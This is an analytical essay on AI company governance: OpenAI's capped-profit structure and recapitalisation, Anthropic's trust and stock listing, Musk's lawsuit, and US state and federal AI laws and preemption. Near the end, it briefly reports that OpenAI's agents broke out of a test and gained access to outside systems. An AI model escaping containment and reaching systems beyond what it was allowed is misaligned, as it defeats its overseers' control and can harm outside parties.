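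Z.ai made this complaint when it announced GLM-5.3. CNA reports that the company argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for defence without depending on a few closed providers. Z.ai had a product to promote, but cost does matter to small teams, though attackers pay the same low prices. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

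*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model. The board could include a wider range of users, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. One participant, Curl's lead maintainer, criticised Mythos Preview publicly, but a company that hopes for access to the next model might be more careful. A board could also have given places to small organisations that were unlikely to become large customers. But it would have had to choose quickly, because defenders had about 20 weeks before an open model caught up, and each week of deliberation would have shortened that head start by 5%.

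## Can a company's legal structure restrain its investors?

When a developer holds back a model, its investors lose income they hoped for. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to structure themselves so that investors could not overrule such a decision. OpenAI limited how much investors could earn and put a nonprofit in charge. Anthropic set no limit on earnings but gave an independent trust the power to choose most of the company's directors.

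### How the capped-profit company worked

In 2019 OpenAI set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, controlled by its nonprofit's board. The partnership employed most of the staff and could give investors and employees a share of future profits. Both groups had to put the Charter ahead of their returns, a condition that OpenAI printed in big purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

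Each investor's returns were capped at a fixed multiple of the investment, and the nonprofit owned everything above the cap. For the first investors, the multiple was 100. As TechCrunch pointed out, the cap on a $10 million investment would matter only after it had produced $1 billion. If the investment produced $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

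Later investors negotiated their own caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. These lower caps probably mattered more than the 100-fold cap, because later investors put in much more money. An investment of $100 million can earn at most $10 billion under a 100-fold cap, but an investment of $10 billion can earn up to $60 billion under a six-fold cap.

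The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. Six such increases would raise the first investor's limit from $1 billion to about $2.99 billion. The nonprofit's share of the $3 billion stake would then fall from $2 billion to $14 million.

Even OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns did little to change what they wanted from the company. An investor with a $10 million stake would gain from every extra dollar of profit until the stake was worth $1 billion, just as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap mainly determined who would get any enormous windfall. Below the cap, OpenAI relied on the nonprofit's control to restrain investors.

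### The board fires Altman

The nonprofit's board used that control on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, so it could not vote against the decision. In this narrow legal sense, the structure worked as OpenAI had designed it to.

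Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board took Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The nonprofit had the right to choose who ran the company, but the staff and Microsoft, the "superstakeholders" of the drift argument, could leave it with a company that had lost most of its employees.

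The OpenAI dispute is weak evidence that investors will defeat a board that puts safety first, because the directors did not give a safety reason for dismissing Altman and explained very little to the staff. Many more employees might have sided with a board that had refused to release a model and could show them the test results behind its decision.

### From conversion to recapitalisation

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation. Investors in the two most recent funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its deadlines for ending that control.

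But OpenAI needed more than its investors' agreement to make the change, because a charity's assets have to serve its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could intervene. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser.

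In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced a change of plan that would keep the nonprofit in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's later *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

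OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft, the largest outside shareholder, therefore remained one of OpenAI's most important suppliers.

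Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object on certain conditions. Bonta's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and they largely match Delaware's:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
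- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, even of a model that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can observe the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create most new kinds of shares with a vote on directors.
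- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

OpenAI also promised California that it would publish the 2018 Charter as a description of the principles it will use. That promise may be why the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website after Altman announced different principles in April 2026. The promise also gives the Charter more legal weight than most statements of corporate values have. OpenAI and California agreed that a San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither can end the agreement alone.

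The conditions have some weak points. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board can give up. California would get advance notice of a change of control and could go to court, but the agreement does not give it a veto. Both states describe the nonprofit's power to appoint directors as "sole" but do not use that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors.

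The overlap between the two boards is probably a bigger problem. A director who approves a product for the company may later have to judge the same product for the nonprofit. OpenAI promised annual training to remind these directors of their separate duties, but training won't remove their reluctance to overrule themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did try to impose their judgement in November 2023, but the outcome supports his point. It isn't clear whether the safety committee played any part in OpenAI's 2026 pauses. If it ordered one against management's wishes, that would be good evidence against Weissman.

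### What the nonprofit gave up

A simple model shows how the recapitalisation changed the nonprofit's financial claim. Let V be the company's value and C the most that all investors and employees together could receive under their caps. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. With a 26% stake, it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C

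The nonprofit gets more from the caps if the company is worth more than that, and more from the stake if the company is worth less. OpenAI has not published its total caps, so the table uses an assumed C of $1 trillion.

| Company's value | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | Nonprofit's claim with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
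| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit exchanged a claim on the returns from extraordinary success for one that is worth a lot even if OpenAI becomes only an ordinary giant company. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely extraordinary success is. If the company will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, keeping the caps is worth more on average than the new claim when the chance of $10 trillion is above about 4%. In 2019 OpenAI said publicly that it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees. Anyone who still believed this would have wanted to keep the caps.

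OpenAI said the caps made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with "many great AGI companies" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2025). Competition probably does make a $10 trillion OpenAI less likely, but if investors had no real chance of reaching the caps, the caps would have cost them almost nothing. A better reason to drop the caps is that ordinary shares are easier to value and sell.

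The caps also gave the nonprofit an incentive to take risks. Suppose the company is worth exactly $1 trillion and could adopt a strategy with an even chance of doubling its value or making it worthless. Under the caps, the nonprofit has nothing to lose and gains an average of $500 billion from the gamble. With a 26% stake, it has $260 billion if it refuses and the same amount on average if it accepts. A charity's directors should not decide safety questions this way under either arrangement, but the new one at least removes a financial reason for them to prefer the riskier strategy.

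The model is too simple in several ways:

- It assumes that the company would be worth the same under both structures. If the caps put investors off, OpenAI would have had less money to grow with, and V would have been smaller.
- It keeps C fixed. If the caps did rise by 20% a year, a C of $1 trillion would become about $2.5 trillion after five years, and the company would have to be worth $3.4 trillion before the caps paid the nonprofit more.
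- It leaves out new investors. Under the caps each of them would have added to C, while now they shrink the nonprofit's percentage. If OpenAI sold new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would fall to 23.4%.
- It leaves out a warrant that entitles the nonprofit to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This returns some of the windfall it gave up.
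- It ignores timing. The nonprofit can sell shares now to pay for its grants, but under the caps it might have waited decades for its first dollar.

It also puts no value on control, which critics of the restructuring cared about more than money.

### Which safeguards survived

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and others, wrote to both attorneys general in May 2025, after OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in control. Its letter argued that control would not be enough. OpenAI's existing agreement with its investors put the mission above profit, but directors of a public benefit corporation, even those chosen by the nonprofit, normally have to balance the two. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who put profit first because they thought the law required it, but their replacements would have the same legal duty.

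The letter also explained why outsiders would struggle to enforce the mission. Only significant shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and nobody had done so in any reported case in more than a decade. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they can protect the mission only as far as the nonprofit can. The nonprofit managed the business under the old structure, but as a shareholder it would mostly be limited to choosing directors and voting on major transactions.

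The campaign listed six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk. They did not all fare equally well.

| Safeguard before the restructuring | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Guaranteed only on safety and security |
| Leaders have a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's directors still have it; the company's directors have it on safety and security |
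| Investors' profits have a cap | Gone |
| Most directors are independent | Kept, though the company's own board decides who counts as independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Absent from both states' conditions |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Still in the Charter, but not in Altman's 2026 principles |

The attorneys general therefore got OpenAI to accept part of the campaign's main request. The campaign wanted the company's leaders to put the mission first in everything, but they now have to do so only on safety and security. It also wanted the nonprofit to be able to dismiss the company's executives and directors, but the published conditions mention only directors.

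A lot depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Charging hospitals in poor countries less for a model would serve OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone, but it has little to do with safety, so the directors can weigh it against profit. Releasing a model a month early to beat Anthropic is both a commercial decision and a safety decision. In such cases, California's agreement in effect gives the nonprofit's committee the right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security. That right is useful only if the committee hears about the decision in time and is willing to say no.

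The public may eventually miss the promise about AGI most. The nonprofit can use OpenAI's models and research for free but does not own them. The company's investors now have an uncapped claim on the profits from AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI has arrived, whichever comes first.

Still, the conditions are much better than the 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. OpenAI's old structure did not prevent that plan, since the company's leaders proposed it and its investors had a financial stake in it. The structure helped because it gave two outside officials the legal power to object.

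### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in the same way. It is a public benefit corporation whose purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On paper, OpenAI's directors now have the stricter safety duty, because Anthropic's directors can balance safety against profit and OpenAI's cannot.

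Anthropic relies more on who its directors are. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trustees can't dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei themselves, NDTV Profit notes, but they could replace four directors with people who would dismiss him.

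The trust did not always use its full power. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, it had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the blogger loops (2026). The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the board split evenly, Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote. The trust, Anthropic's safeguard against its own management, therefore needed one more appointee for a majority.

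Since the listing, the founders have had much more say than investors over the three board seats that the trust does not fill. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of those three directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote. The takeover that Hart and Zingales worried about, in which a bidder buys a clean company to make it dirty, is nearly impossible because somebody who bought every share on sale to the public would still have less than half the votes.

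It is less clear who can change the trust itself. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation barred shareholders from converting the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. But Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, and loops assumes the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

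If thezvi is right, the trust can protect the mission from outside investors but not from the founders and staff acting together, and they too have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founders' holdings of about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. At the offer price of $83, they were worth $141 billion, or around $20 billion for each founder. The founders may well be more committed to safety than a pension fund would be. But the trust may depend on their continued support, which matters to anyone who buys shares because of it.

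The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need longer to replace them.

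At that point the trust would matter much more. Thezvi expects it to run Anthropic in practice, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is known for his work in global health. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Experienced executives may be good at resisting pressure from shareholders, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

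### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 recapitalisation.

Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk had testified that he understood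 the full extent of the change only in 2023. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the claims.

So the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so. Musk promised to appeal. His company xAI has brought an appeal against OpenAI in a separate case about trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

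Musk was an awkward defender of the charity. In 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla, and by the time he sued, he also owned a competitor. But a donor with better motives could have had the same trouble with the deadline, because OpenAI changed gradually over several years. A donor who waits to see where such changes are leading may run out of time to sue. Jennings and Bonta were in a better position because they could set conditions before the recapitalisation.

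### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 did not give investors control, but it may affect how the company behaves. Employees, customers and journalists can now check its share price every day. Amodei said on the first day of trading that the money only strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times. The money does make Anthropic less dependent on its next investor. But the founders generally have to wait up to a year before selling their shares, so until then they have a personal reason to worry about the price.

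A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Shareholders in a private Delaware public benefit corporation need at least 2% of the shares to ask a court to enforce the public purpose, but once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Two percent of Anthropic was worth more than $20 billion at the offer price, so the lower threshold makes a lawsuit by a small group of concerned shareholders realistic for the first time. They would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to balance the company's interests, which is a vague standard.

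In one respect, Anthropic has fewer safeguards than an ordinary listed company. Nasdaq, where its shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, and it has put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on its nominating committee, The Standard reports. The trust still has the final choice of four directors, but she now helps decide who the other candidates are.

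OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for its own listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Altman has since ruled out listing this year, calling it "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety. If OpenAI does list, new shareholders will not be able to take over the board by buying shares, as long as the nonprofit keeps its special class of shares.

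But a stock market listing would quickly show the nonprofit how much the value of its stake fell after it blocked a release. Its safety committee can stop a release, but the nonprofit also owns a large part of the company whose revenue depends on that release. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by the time of Musk's trial, a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of a 26% stake by about $22 billion. The committee's members are supposed to ignore that loss.

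## What do developers ask of lawmakers?

A company's board can restrain only that company. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they also want laws that would restrain their rivals. The changes they asked legislators to make to actual bills are the best guide to what kind of law they want.

Developers' requests have changed with the politics. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to asking for help to grow and beat China. In 2026 they began asking for regulation again.

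| Law | Main duties | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Document general-purpose models; assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable | Lobbied for lighter treatment, 2022; signed the Code, 2025 | Signed the Code, 2025 | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire a yearly auditor | Opposed, August 2024 | Sought amendments, July 2024; cautiously favourable, August 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
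| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance, August 2025; supportive by June 2026 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Supportive, December 2025 | Critical, June 2025; supportive, December 2025 | Signed, December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
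| Illinois SB 315 | Report on catastrophic risks and incidents, protect whistleblowers | Supportive, June 2026 | Backed recent state transparency laws in general, 2026 | Enacted, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mostly fall on the organisations that assess AI, not on developers | Endorsed, 9 September 2026 | Backed both | Signed, 9 September 2026 |

### Europe's AI Act and its code

The EU's first draft of the AI Act put strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. In 2022 legislators considered extending those duties to general-purpose models, because customers could use these models for almost anything. Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported, based on European Commission documents, that OpenAI had argued against this. OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could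 use it in high-risk ways.

This is a reasonable distinction, since a hospital knows much more than OpenAI about how it uses a model. It would also have left most of the duties with OpenAI's customers. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own, lighter set of duties, with extra ones for the most capable. That was close to what OpenAI wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar things and some European governments also wanted light rules, so OpenAI wasn't solely responsible for the outcome.

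The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI (2026) claims to have been the first US company to sign it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed too. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show that it does in some other way.

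### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care and their model then caused a catastrophe. Early versions also let California's attorney general sue before any harm had occurred, and created a state agency to oversee developers.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove both of those provisions and rely on liability after harm occurs. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the amended bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should handle risks to national security. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size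 and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

OpenAI's preference for federal law was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. But Congress was not close to passing anything comparable, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between a state law and no law.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended that developers disclose more and let outsiders verify it. SB 53 followed in 2025. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. SB 53 creates no special liability for catastrophes and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

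Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, so the change would have spared the company most of the new work the bill required. After the bill became law, Meta called it a positive step.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

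The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million and brought most of the text into line with SB 53, though New York kept a tighter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for the amended bill, while asking for a federal law.

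OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 came very late. On 9 September, its policy chief endorsed them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), as part of a group of four California bills that included others on children's chatbots and gene synthesis. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only the governor, who signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day (The Standard, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*). Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* (NDTV) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

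Neither law requires much of OpenAI. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for designating organisations that can assess AI risks, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that the law does not make developers hire these organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must meet independence standards. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers.

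### From safety framework to statute

Safety frameworks were voluntary at first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised governments they would publish one. The EU Code then made a framework part of the recommended way to comply with the AI Act, and SB 53 required large developers in California to publish one.

Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework risked bad publicity, but now it also risks a fine. But the developer still writes most of the promises in the framework itself. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, SB 53 required it to publish the new version and a justification, but did not require it to keep the pledge.

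CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with EU rules and companies' own policies up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. People who believe in leading by example can argue that a few developers showed that frameworks were practical, others copied them, and legislators then made them compulsory for companies that might otherwise have dropped them. Sceptics can reply that the companies got a law requiring what they already did, as the former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study predicted, and avoided a stricter one.

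Several provisions that went beyond existing practice were dropped. SB 1047 originally allowed lawsuits before any harm had occurred, but legislators removed this after Anthropic objected. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases was also removed. The requirement to publish a framework, which the leading developers already did, remained through every round of changes. Up to the end of 2025, the sceptics therefore have the better explanation of what the laws contain. But this doesn't show that the companies got their way by lobbying alone. Newsom's experts had independently recommended transparency, and Newsom, who had just vetoed a strict bill, was unlikely to sign another.

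The two accounts are also compatible. A law can cost Anthropic almost nothing and still improve the behaviour of a less careful competitor.

Since June 2026 the leading companies have asked lawmakers to require more than the companies were already doing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported several state transparency laws but that transparency was no longer enough. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed compulsory testing, outside evaluators and fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $68 billion a year, even a fine of 0.1% of revenue would be $68 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The framework would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so it would be hard to argue that it is meant to burden start-ups with paperwork.

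### What preemption does

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even where a company could obey both federal and state rules. Both are called preemption.

Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's law requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule is a ceiling, New York has to accept 15 days. If it is a floor, New York can keep its rule, and a developer can comply with both laws by reporting within 72 hours.

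The technology industry wants to avoid following 50 different sets of rules. In December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that such inconsistencies could be especially expensive for small businesses. This problem is real but comes from online-safety laws. The frontier laws in California and New York apply only to very large developers and have mostly the same requirements.

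CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. More than 90% of the saving therefore depends on a disputed forecast that state laws would slow AI adoption.

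Attempts at preemption have mostly failed in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force had an early success in Colorado, where xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that the department joined the case two weeks later and that a court stopped enforcement within days. Colorado's legislators then advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one.

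In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought that, as written, its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

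Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force, but she has not released the full text.

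### OpenAI's two aims

OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It also supports overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

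These aims are compatible if Congress passes a law at least as strong as the state laws and keeps it up to date. OpenAI's list of minimum requirements includes tests for severe risks, published frameworks, yearly independent audits, incident reports, protection against model theft, and penalties. If a federal law with all of these replaced SB 53, Californians would lose little protection at first, and people in states with no frontier AI law would gain a lot.

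The aims conflict when a state wants to go further than Congress. OpenAI praises states as laboratories, but its plan would stop them from experimenting with frontier safety while still letting them experiment with subjects such as youth protection and electricity. If a new danger appeared a year after the federal law passed, California would have to wait for Congress to act. Lehane wrote in September that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which is hard to reconcile with a federal ceiling.

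A conflict also arises if Congress passes a weak law. OpenAI's agenda makes preemption conditional on a "comprehensive" framework, which should rule out preemption by such a law. But in his September essay, Lehane said OpenAI would support bills that "materially" raise the safety bar, which is an easier test. He did not discuss preemption there, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept it in a bill that passed only the easier test.

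OpenAI would also give the government less power over releases than Anthropic would. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. If CAISI were short of staff, it might therefore only delay some releases.

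### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's June framework sets stricter conditions for preemption. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if it passes a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only for specific functions such as testing, licensing evaluators and related reporting. People could still sue developers under state law, and courts would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour. If California passed a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, OpenAI's plan would probably override it because the law concerns a frontier risk, but Anthropic's framework would leave it in place unless Congress had expressly taken over that function.

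Anthropic's lobbyists later gave a few congressional offices a draft bill, which Politico obtained that autumn. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In return, it would require safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and regular assessments by independent evaluators. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could block a model only after showing that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other agency could stop the model on its own authority.

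Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the June framework and therefore failed Anthropic's own test for preemption. Nathan Calvin thought it would leave people less protected than existing law does, partly because it would stop state courts from suspending dangerous models. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects these and other reactions. Bullock, by contrast, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but he found its emergency powers weaker. He added that Anthropic might fear a president who would abuse such powers against a company he disliked. In February, the government had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so that fear has some basis.

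Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the framework, meant for discussion, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. His response appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down. He defended the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people, saying it came directly from California law.

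SB 53 and Anthropic's draft use the same number, SB 53 to define the disasters that a developer has to plan for and the draft to decide when the government may intervene. By the time officials can prove that a disaster on that scale is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it. Cimino said the draft would require a developer to report a model that broke out of a test and gained access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the damage from that attack was far below the draft's threshold for blocking a model.

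The requirement for a court order is easier to defend because the June framework had already listed court enforcement as one way to prevent abuse. But that framework let the agency act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while Anthropic's private draft requires an imminent risk, which is a much harder standard to meet.

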